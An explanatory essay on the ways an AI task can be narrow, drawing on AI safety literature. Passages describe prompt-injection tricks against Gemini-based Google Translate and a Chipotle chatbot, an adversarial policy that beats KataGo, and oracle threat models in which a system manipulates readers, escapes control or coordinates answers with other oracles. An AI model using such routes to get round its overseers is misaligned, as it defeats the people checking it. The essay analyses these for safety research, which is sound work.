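# What makes a task narrow: inputs, outputs, objective or the variety of solutions it demands

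## What do people mean when they call a task narrow?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long divided their systems into narrow and general ones. The usual example of a narrow system is a program that can only play chess, while a general system would handle most of the intellectual work that people do. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* described "narrow AI" as the making of programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem proving. If all of these areas are narrow, narrowness cannot simply mean that there is little to know. Chess has 64 squares and a short rulebook, but a diagnostician draws on much of biology, and a theorem prover may face any problem that a mathematician can write down.

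Several proposals for making advanced AI safer rely on giving each system a narrow task, and whether they work depends on what the designers keep narrow. People use "narrow" to mean at least four different properties of a task, and a task can have one without the others.

### Tasks, instances and policies

A task has three parts: a distribution of inputs (which inputs can turn up, and how often), a set of allowed outputs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. An instance is a single input that needs an answer or an action. For a spam filter, the inputs are the emails that reach a mail server, the allowed outputs are "spam" and "not spam", the scoring rule counts mistakes, and each email is an instance. Machine-learning researchers use "task" in much the same way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) splits a task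 into the training distribution and the objective function that scores the model during training. It leaves the allowed outputs implicit, but they need to be listed separately because so many claims about narrowness concern them.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it outputs. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022), a philosophical paper on what kind of thing can be intelligent, defines a minimal agent as little more than a policy from states and rewards to actions, plus the machinery that carries it out. A policy belongs to the system, not to the task, so two spam filters can face the same task with quite different policies. One might look up the sender in a blacklist, while the other weighs every word of the message.

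### Four ways for a task to be narrow

Someone who calls a task narrow may mean any of the following:

- The input domain is small: only a limited range of inputs can turn up.
- The output format is tight: every answer has to be, say, a single bit, a number or a legal move.
- The objective is single: one rule scores every output.
- The solution variety is low: a few methods are enough to do well on all the instances.

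Adding two three-digit numbers is narrow in all these respects. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible inputs. The output is a whole number between 200 and 1,998. The score depends only on whether the answer is right. The method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying, solves every instance, so a task can have many instances and still need only one method.

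The task of answering any yes/no question has a single objective, to answer correctly, and an output of only one bit. The small output does nothing to reduce the variety of solutions the task demands, which is almost unlimited. Deciding whether 2 + 3 equals 5 takes arithmetic, while deciding whether a film review is favourable takes a grasp of tone. Deciding whether the ring road is the fastest way to the hospital takes a map and a traffic report, and deciding whether Kennedy's killer acted alone takes a historian's judgment of evidence. Skill at one of these is not much help with the others, and there is no limit to the further questions that could be asked.

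In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) used a similar handful of questions to argue that question answering is a format, meaning a way of posing a problem to a machine, rather than a task. Such questions, they noted, have almost nothing in common except the question mark. To test whether understanding the question is part of the work, they suggested replacing each question with a number. A system that only has to say whether a film review is favourable loses nothing, since the same number can stand for the question every time. The replacement fails for arbitrary yes/no questions, because nobody can list them in advance and the system has to understand the wording to know what is being asked. Two tasks can therefore share a one-bit output and differ enormously in what they demand. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering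 datasets, contains the same warning about "extractive" question answering, where the answer is a stretch of text copied from a passage. Researchers often discuss it as one coherent problem, but the datasets in that format contain wildly different ones.

### Narrow tasks, narrow data and narrow systems

All four properties belong to the task. People also call training data and finished systems narrow, and arguments go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

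Whether or not written translation counts as narrow, it shows that a task can be bounded without limiting what a system learns in order to do it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report on how very capable AI might develop, calls translation a bounded, episodic task. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and then the task ends. Yet Drexler expects a translation system to improve with training on indefinitely broad collections of text, and with deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry, since knowing some chemistry helps in translating chemistry papers.

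A narrow system can do only a few things, whatever task its developers trained it on. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale of generality. A G.0 system can do nothing in any domain. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks with a common structure, G.3 several domains that require different cognitive abilities, G.4 most domains of human cognitive work, and G.5 all of them. They rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat models from 2022 and 2024, at G.3. The models of late 2026 would probably rate higher.

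Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects the textbook definition of narrow systems, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, because it no longer distinguishes them from other systems. A language model translates, summarizes and writes code, and calling it narrow because it "only does language" makes the word "domain" meaningless. Kriuk instead calls a system narrow in a given setting if a human has to adjust it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for different behaviour. By this standard, an image classifier that needs retraining for each new hospital is narrow. Large general-purpose models are mostly narrow too, because people keep having to rewrite their prompts, retrain them or rebuild the tools around them. Narrowness in this sense is a matter of degree, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower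 than one that needs ten.

The two definitions can classify the same model in opposite ways. ChatGPT-3.5 is fairly general on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but narrow by Kriuk's definition. These classifications don't contradict each other, because Kriuk explicitly separates narrowness from capability. That separation limits how far Kriuk's definition can support a safety argument. A system's dependence on human adjustment matters for keeping control of it, but doesn't limit what it can do once somebody has written the right prompt. A very capable and dangerous model could remain narrow in Kriuk's sense for as long as people did the prompting.

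Neither definition can be used to tell whether a task is narrow, either. A person can use a G.3 model only to add three-digit numbers. That task is extremely narrow, but the system still has all its other abilities.

### One task or many?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires that tasks can be counted. AlphaGo is at G.1 because Go counts as one task, but someone who treated openings, endgames and estimating territory as separate tasks with a common structure could argue for G.2. Philosophers call the question of what makes something one task rather than two the problem of task individuation. Barack and Jaegle consider it a case of the wider question of how to count distinct cognitive capacities, which they describe as unresolved.

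They examine a candidate rule under which each task gets a mathematical description, together with what its symbols stand for, and two tasks count as distinct if neither description reduces to the other. They find three problems with this rule. Two theorists may describe the same task differently. Different tasks may have formally identical descriptions, so that only details of the context tell them apart. And the context can change the task even when its stated content stays the same. For example, a maths exam with a calculator calls on different skills from the same exam without one.

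Counting can also go wrong in machine learning, because two different task descriptions may agree on every observed case. Hubinger and colleagues give an example, though they use it for another purpose. A program is trained to find its way through mazes to a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are different tasks, but in those mazes they reward exactly the same behaviour. The training data therefore fit both, even if the programmers are sure which task they set. Only a maze with a blue door, or with a red object that is not a door, would separate the two tasks.

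Defining a task by its inputs, outputs and scoring rule makes it clear that someone still has to choose where to draw its boundary. Any two tasks, A and B, can be merged into one. A coin flip decides which task supplies the next input, and the input is labelled A or B. Any output that either task allows is permitted, and the answer is scored by the rule of the task on the label. The result has a distribution of inputs, a set of outputs and a scoring rule, so it is a task. Repeating the step can merge any number of tasks. Barack and Jaegle make the corresponding point about the test suites that developers use to measure general intelligence. They say that a suite of many tests defines one specific task, which is to get the highest score on that suite. Tasks can be split just as easily. Of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, 108,900 involve no carrying, and a teacher could treat those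 as a separate task.

This freedom does not affect the four kinds of narrowness equally. Merging two tasks easily gives them a single objective, since "score each answer by the rule for its label" is one rule. The output format can also stay as narrow as before if both tasks already accept the same kind of answer, and Gardner and colleagues note that translation and sentiment labelling can both be written as questions with text answers. But a system that does well on the merged task still needs whatever methods A and B needed separately. Redescribing tasks does not change the variety of solutions they demand, which is a reason to take that variety more seriously than the number of tasks or objectives. However, variety is also hard to count, because, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, one can divide an environment into instances at several levels, and the count depends on the level.

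### Why the distinction matters for safety

Drexler's remarks on translation are part of a larger proposal. Developers could build many bounded AI services that together do what a general agent could do, instead of building one general agent that pursues its own goals. Services that specialize in development would create new ones. The hope is that a system that finishes a job and stops has little reason to scheme about the future of the world.

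Hubinger and colleagues took up the idea for a different reason, which depends on a distinction between two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process that searches for a good model. It is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model step by step to improve its score. A learned optimizer, which they call a "mesa-optimizer", is a trained model that itself searches when it runs, looking through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that rate highly by some objective represented inside it. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal process, not its results. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

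Learned optimizers worry them because the base optimizer selects models by their training scores and does not choose the objectives those models learn. The maze program might have become skilled at searching for red things. In a building with blue doors, an incompetent program would get lost, but this one would competently plan a route to the wrong place because it was pursuing an objective that nobody chose.

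Hubinger and colleagues suggested that keeping training tasks highly restricted might make models that search less likely, and they cited Drexler's AI services as one way to do this. In 2019 this was a hypothesis, supported by a toy model rather than an experiment. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a model that searches. Search becomes worthwhile when instances of a task vary too much for a fixed set of rules to cover, and the model has to work out what to do in each case.

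On this reasoning, it would mainly help to restrict the variety of solutions a task demands. Limiting a model to one-bit answers would not do this if the questions could be about anything, and limiting each system to a single game would not reliably do it either. Go is a single game with a fixed board, a tight output format and one objective, and AlphaGo is at the lowest level that any working system can occupy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Yet Hubinger and colleagues cite Go and chess among the cases that favour search. The best programs for both games at the time relied on a search procedure that their programmers had written by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like it.

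## Does limiting the inputs or the outputs make a task narrow?

Go also shows that the number of possible inputs is a poor measure of how narrow a task is. Tic-tac-toe has at most 3^9 = 19,683 positions, because each of its nine squares holds a cross, a nought or a blank. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and Go on the standard board has about 2 × 10^170. If a narrow task were one with few inputs, Go would be a very broad task, yet people often use board games as examples of narrow tasks.

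### One method for many positions

Hubinger and colleagues point out that Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) have vast numbers of board states, but one high-level strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. In a tree search, a program considers its possible moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those replies, and so on. The branches multiply too fast for any computer to follow them all to the end of the game, so the program needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which branches to explore and judge how promising a position is.

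AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), learned its heuristics by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and one number estimating the result of the game. A search then simulates many continuations, at each step favoring moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led to good positions. After each game, gradient descent adjusts the network to bring its estimated result closer to the real one and its move probabilities closer to the probabilities produced by the search. The network gradually learns to predict what a search would find, which gives the next search a better starting point.

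Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled some random noise to the typical number of legal moves. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program 60 to 40. The games differ a good deal. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, while chess pawns only move forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. In shogi, a captured piece changes sides and can return to play. *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that such differences in move patterns do not call for different kinds of program.

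"One method" needs qualifying, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network could not have played chess. DeepMind used the same training procedure and form of search for every game, but the heuristics differed, so anyone who counts heuristics as methods would count at least three. A huge number of inputs does rule out memorizing the answers.

When there are few enough possible inputs, a system can memorize the right outputs. Hubinger and colleagues mention "tabular" models, which learn the right output for every input separately, and note that such a model will never be a learned optimizer. A table is enough for tic-tac-toe. But a task that a table can handle may still be varied. Suppose an exam always has the same 20 questions, one on tax law, one on knot theory, one on Byzantine coins and so on. A table of 20 answers is enough to pass, although whoever filled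 it in needed a lawyer, a mathematician and a historian. Limiting the inputs this severely makes the system simple because the people who build it work out the answers beforehand.

### What a small input domain does for testing

A better argument for limiting inputs is that it makes a system easier to test. Coverage is the share of possible inputs that have been tested. A computer that checks a thousand sums per second can try all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers in 13.5 minutes. If the system always gives the same answer to the same sum, the results show how it will answer each of these sums. Full coverage is possible for some small games too. Chess on a three-by-three board has 54,687,564 legal positions, and by 2004 enthusiasts had worked out the best move in each.

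Tabulating the answer for every input soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. For ordinary chess, complete tables exist only for positions with at most seven pieces. A machine that checked a billion positions per second for a billion years would cover about one in 10^19 chess positions, and a far smaller share of Go positions.

Testers can only sample larger domains. Suppose they try n random inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, they can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than 0.03% of inputs. This result doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so 10,000 random Go positions are as informative as 10,000 random sums. It does assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test inputs.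 An opponent who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption, even if every input is within the domain.

This has happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. Its training used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The adversary was still so weak at Go that amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and ignoring the danger to that ring until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

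Every move in those games was legal, so all of KataGo's inputs were within the task's domain. The adversary led the game into positions that had apparently come up too rarely in training for KataGo to learn to handle. KataGo could have played millions of games against ordinary opponents without revealing the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this fault in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and none of them removed it. They chose Go partly because it seemed to favour the defender, since the programs play far better than people and an attacker has only a limited set of moves on each turn. They first tested a version of KataGo whose developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. It never lost to the original adversary. But after they trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, it won 92% of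 the time with a slight variation on its old strategy. Next they ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, still won 81% of its games. Replacing KataGo's network with one of a different architecture did not remove the weakness either.

The defences helped somewhat, since the nine-round defender was harder to beat when it had more time to search. But most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring trick, and people find the variants no harder to deal with than the original. Limiting the moves available each turn gave little protection because moves combine. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus passing, but a game between experts lasts about 150 moves. A developer who wants the benefit of coverage therefore has to count whole sequences of inputs,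 or make sure that nobody hostile chooses them.

### When an input can carry instructions

Every Go position poses the same kind of problem, finding a good move, but sentences can pose many kinds. If a task's scoring rule rewards following the instructions in the input, its inputs include instances of every task that can be described in words. The instruction then specifies which task to perform, as the label does in a merged task, except that users can write instructions that the designers never thought of.

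Restricting the topic of the inputs does little to narrow a task. Suppose a game continues stories that players write, but accepts only fantasy. One player can write that the gatekeeper will let the party through once the wizard has added 417 and 385. Another can have a scribe ask for a spell, written in Python, that sorts a list of names alphabetically. Both inputs are fantasy, but good continuations of them contain a correct sum and a working program, because restricting what players write about doesn't limit what they can ask for.

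This is more or less what happened with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing by training it further on a smaller set of chosen texts, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) concludes that the game, which seemed to have one purpose, carried the full range of GPT-3's capabilities. According to the paper, these included adding three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy, a skill that smaller versions of the model almost entirely lacked.

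AI Dungeon probably didn't give players GPT-3's full range. The game's maker, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), called it a poor test of what GPT-3 could do. When players wrote their own opening, the first reply came from GPT-2, an older and weaker model, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. The developers had also disabled some outputs, and the model saw only about the last thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) of the story. Players therefore reached a weakened GPT-3, though it would still talk about any subject, even in a game about dungeons.

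Instructions only have this effect if the system can follow them. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, contrast the game AI Dungeon with a facial recognition system, which is useless without an image and can recognize other objects only as far as its training allows. They argue that users could not adapt a narrow system to a new task the way players adapted the game.

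Google Translate has since provided an almost controlled comparison. Google moved the service to its Gemini language models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Users soon found that they could type a question in Chinese, add an instruction in English below it, and get an answer instead of a translation. One user obtained dangerous instructions this way. The trick worked in the new "Advanced" mode but not in the older "Classic" mode, according to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*. Both modes accepted the same text and had the same job, so the difference lay in the systems. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, written by a user who repeated the experiment, infers that task-specific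 training had not created a firm boundary between content to process and instructions to follow.

Strictly speaking, the translation task did not become broader. A correct translation of an instruction is the same instruction in another language, so the chatty answers would count as mistakes under a scoring rule for translation. The open text box gave users access to the model's other abilities, which nobody had meant to offer. With AI Dungeon, it is harder to separate the task from those other abilities, because a good game master is supposed to go along with what the players want.

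Designers who want a narrow input domain have to restrict the form of the input, for instance to menu choices, measurements or board positions. A rule about subject matter is far weaker, because the model itself has to apply it. The customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, had a topic as limited as ordering fast food, but in March 2026 people noticed that it would answer programming questions and write Python code, as Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* recounts. Developers then connected the chatbot to a coding tool, a project Downes (2026) discusses in *ChipotlAI-Max*, and the company changed its product to stop them. An order form with tick boxes would have taken the same orders and could not have passed on a request for code.

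### One output format, many tasks

Limiting a model's outputs restricts each answer, but not what a series of answers can convey. Such limits look sturdier than limits on inputs because a few lines of ordinary software can enforce them, for example by discarding everything except "yes" or "no". But a series of yes/no answers can carry anything that text can, only more slowly. If 1,048,576 (2^20) options are numbered in binary from 0, with 20 digits each, then 20 questions can identify any one of them by asking whether each digit is a 1. Extracting a page of 2,000 characters in the same way, at eight bits per character, takes 16,000 questions.

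A task can remain unsolved even if it has only one input and three allowed outputs. One example is to determine whether White wins, loses or draws from the opening position of chess if both sides play perfectly. Experts generally believe the answer is a draw, but nobody has proved it.

Developers have moved many language-processing tasks into one format. They used to build a different final stage for each task. A sentiment classifier ended in one output per label, and a translation system ended in a component that produced sentences. In 2018 researchers at Salesforce released decaNLP, a set of ten tasks that included translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and turning questions into database queries. They framed all ten as question answering, so a single model could read a passage and a question such as "What is the summary?" and reply in words.

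Google's T5 model followed in 2019 and used text for every input and output. Each input began with a short phrase that named the task, such as "translate English to German" or "summarize". Even to score how similar two sentences were, the model wrote a number as text, such as "2.6", because the developers had rounded the training scores to the nearest 0.2 and treated them as strings. Every task used the same training objective of predicting the next piece of the correct output.

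The tasks came to share a text format because text can express a label, a number, a legal argument or a computer program. Requiring text output therefore excludes hardly anything. European regulators treat the kinds of output a model can generate as one sign of whether it is general, but this tests the model rather than the task, and a text model may be used for a very narrow task.

T5 also illustrates two ways to limit an output. On a classification task with three labels, nothing prevented the model from writing "hamburger". The developers counted any such answer as wrong and reported that they never saw one. The scoring rule discouraged the answer, whereas a filter on the output would have made it impossible. The difference hardly matters for everyday accuracy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who worries that a model might produce bad outputs on purpose, because a penalty in training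 works only if the model has learned what the penalty was supposed to teach.

### Answers too short to do harm

The safety argument that does rest on narrow outputs depends on removing the dangerous ones. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would let it escape. Under these assumptions, the oracle will give that answer. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" must therefore choose from a short list of answers from which the designers have removed the dangerous ones.

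An answer of k bits can take at most 2^k values. If the answer is all that the reader learns from the system, each value leads the reader to one course of action, so the system can steer the reader among at most 2^k actions. One bit allows two actions, and five bits allow 32. This limit does not depend on how intelligent the system is, which is unusual and attractive in a safety argument. Free text is far less restrictive, because even if each letter of English prose carries only about one bit of information, a sentence of 100 letters leaves room for 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30.

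With 32 possible answers, people can also decide in advance what they will do in response to each one. This covers every output, even when there are far too many inputs to test. They need to do this because the bound limits how many actions the system can bring about, but not how harmful those actions are. If the question is whether to connect the system to the internet, one bit is enough to cause a disaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want designers to make sure that no answer on the list could lead to an escape. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate with any confidence.

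The bound also assumes that the oracle conveys information only through its answer. If the oracle can choose when to reply, and its readers can distinguish 16 delays, the timing adds four bits and raises the number of possible messages from 32 to 512.

The argument does not require the task to be narrow in any other sense. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that has to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's actual rank. Naming the best company earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. With 32 companies, the answer takes five bits, yet choosing well could draw on knowledge of technology, politics, the weather and investors' moods. Limiting bandwidth is a way to get some use out of a broad and possibly hostile system, and is not evidence that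 the system is narrow.

Limiting an oracle to short answers does not remove every kind of manipulation. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to make predictions that come true because people hear them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) links this danger to freedom of phrasing, since an oracle that words its own answers can look for wording that makes them come true. But an oracle that can only pick a company from a short list still chooses which one to name, and if investors rush to buy whatever it names, it can make almost any company on the list the week's best performer. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a similar effect in a toy model, where a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of what the oracle had predicted. A company on course for a profit of 6 that heard a prediction of 6 ended up with 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. They advise asking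 a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.

The more damaging objection concerns repeated questions. If readers act on n answers taken together, the bound rises from 2^k to 2^(kn). A service that gives a million one-bit answers a day releases 125 kilobytes, enough for a long pamphlet. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous in combination. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they request the second. If they can judge only the complete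 answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and both can be rewarded for it.

The original bound held whatever the oracle's objective was, but with this reply it holds only if that objective gives no weight to later answers. Designers can reward each answer separately, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that training does not let them choose the objective a learned optimizer ends up with. An oracle rewarded one answer at a time might still learn an objective that depends on what happens afterwards. Supporters of the output limit hoped it would work without a theory of the oracle's objective. It does for a single question, but a long series requires such a theory.

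The other difficulty is that limiting the outputs makes the oracle less useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that designers who are unsure how long a dangerous message has to be may, to be safe, have to choose a list of answers much smaller than ideal. Five bits can pick one of 32 candidate drugs but cannot describe a new one. The design is more flexible than it sounds, because people can judge some answers by comparison. To find out which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. For longer answers, the best questions are those that people can split into small parts and check part by part, as they sometimes can with a proof. But a translation, a design for a machine or a plan for a company usually makes sense only as a whole, and people mostly want outputs like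 these from a capable system.

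## Does a single objective make a task narrow?

Translations, designs and plans are too varied for a tight output format, so a system that produces them would have to be narrow in some other way, perhaps in its objective. But a single objective does not always make a system narrow. AlphaZero trained each of its networks to win at one game, and each could play only that game. Language models also start with a single objective, predicting the next word, yet they have become the most general AI systems in use.

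### Predicting the next word

During training, a model is given the beginning of a text, x_1, …, x_t, and assigns a probability P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) to every token x_{t+1} that might follow. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, and 1/8 gives three. Gradient descent adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

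Before GPT-2, one method hid 15% of the words in a text and trained the model to fill them in. According to *Foundations of GenIR* (2025), an overview of generative models, models trained this way had little ability to take on new tasks without further training. GPT-2's creators proposed that any language task could be recast as predicting what comes next. For example, a user can get a translation by typing an English sentence followed by "In French:" and letting the model continue.

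In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages. It began to learn translation, summarization and question answering without being trained specifically for them. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four existing systems without using the test's 127,000-plus training examples.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an intuitive example in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose that on the last page of a mystery novel, the detective is about to name the murderer. The next word is a name, and guessing it well requires following the plot. If there are eight suspects, a model that has missed every clue can only give each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of three bits. A model that has correctly narrowed the list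 to two has a loss of one bit.

Next-word prediction applies the same scoring rule to all text, and that rule rewards knowing chemistry when the text is a chemistry paper and Greek grammar when it is in Greek. If one kind of passage makes up a share f of the training text, and a skill lowers the penalty there by s bits per token, learning the skill lowers the average penalty by f × s. With f = 0.1% and s = 0.5, the improvement is only 0.0005 bits per token, but it is still an improvement. Next-word prediction is in effect a huge number of tasks merged into one, with the preceding text indicating which task applies.

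A single objective can be enough to train a system on a great many tasks. In a 2018 talk, a few months before GPT-2 appeared, Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything in the world with a single objective. Drexler asked what reward function would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. Drexler was right that these are many tasks. Next-word prediction still covers the chemistry and the Greek, although it doesn't teach a robot to play tennis.

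Sutskever also recalled that people once expected any program that could play chess to be capable of much else, and that chess turned out to be quite narrow. Chess and next-word prediction each have one objective, so the number of objectives can't explain why chess produced specialists and next-word prediction produced generalists. The better explanation is that text contains far more kinds of problem than chess does.

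The mystery novel example shows that the objective rewards following the plot, but not that training will find a way to do it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task in which training can fail to find what the objective rewards. Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit has its own set of four task bits. When only one control bit is on, the network has to output whether the number of ones in that bit's set is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do this for all 16 bits together. The task has five subtasks but only one objective and a one-bit output.

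Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five subtasks, and 27 of them learned the 16-bit subtask within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-bit subtask alone did. The objective rewarded the skill in both cases. The easier subtasks probably helped because a network that can already work out the four small answers only has to combine them. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. But the result shows that a narrow skill can be much easier to learn from broad training.

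In an earlier version of the task, some subtasks were much rarer than others. The average penalty fell smoothly, while the networks learned different subtasks at different times. A developer who watched only the average could not have told which subtasks a network had learned.

### Social media, translation or next-token prediction?

If we judge how general a system is by what people use it for, the answer depends on how we describe the use, as El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) show in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. Suppose a social network has a language model translate its users' posts. We could describe that use as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". If the use is social media, the model looks very general, but then encryption and the simple programs that package data for transmission should count as even more general. If the use is next-token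 prediction, the same model doing the same work looks highly specialized.

Weighting uses by their financial value also leads to odd results. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately defined general AI by the money a system brings in. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that, by this definition, Aladdin, the software the investment company BlackRock uses to manage assets, would be much more general than a language model.

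They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. As a rough measure, they look at its application programming interface (API), the list of functions that other programs can call. Tasks performed only internally don't count, so they would call a large company specialized if it offered its customers only a few well-specified services, even though it also does its own accounting, sales and personnel work. Designers can therefore control how specialized a system is by choosing which functions it offers.

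This measure works poorly for a system whose only function is next-token prediction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may have trillions of parameters and still count as specialized. But its users can ask for a poem, a proof or a computer program by writing the beginning of one. Counting functions therefore gives only one task, even though users can request more than anyone could list.

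The requirement that services be well specified might exclude next-token prediction, since nobody can say in general what the right continuation of a text is. But a reading strict enough to exclude it would also exclude a dedicated translation service, since El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider translation extremely hard to specify too.

### Single objectives and bounded ones

Drexler thinks a task can be focused without a formal specification. People who build translation systems never write down exactly what translation is. The training data, the scoring and the limits on computing define the job implicitly. It matters more to Drexler's argument that the job is bounded. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

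An objective can be single without being bounded. Drexler imagines a learning system with internet access whose only objective is to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make sure they do. A bounded job can also have several objectives. A traveller might want a ticket that is cheap, fast and refundable, and want the search to stop after ten minutes.

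A task with a bounded objective can also demand many methods. Each instance of next-word prediction ends after a single token, but together the instances draw on knowledge of almost everything people write about.

Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. In the 2018 talk, Drexler argued that a translation system could be superintelligent and still not be an agent, because it is just a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Drexler wrote in 2019 that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and that applying more intelligence to that goal would not widen it.

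Drexler's safety argument is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom holds that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler argues that they help only with goals that extend far enough into the future. If taking over some computers requires 100 units of effort and brings in one unit of benefit a day, it is worthwhile only for a goal that lasts more than 100 days. A system that has ten seconds to translate a sentence therefore has no reason to do it. A more intelligent system might find easier ways to take over computers, but it would still have little to gain from keeping them if its goal ends with the sentence.

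But a time limit isn't enough. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The system has a single objective that concerns only chess, but "the best possible" sets no limit on effort. Drexler therefore wants objectives that are limited in scope as well as time, and that penalize a system for the resources it uses and for effects outside its task.

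Drexler expected these penalties to restrict a system's abilities too, because unneeded abilities take resources to build and run. Just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route.

Developers have since found it cheaper to keep the unneeded abilities. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Michaud and colleagues observe that by 2025 the most competent systems in any field were general, and most specialized models were general models with some extra training.

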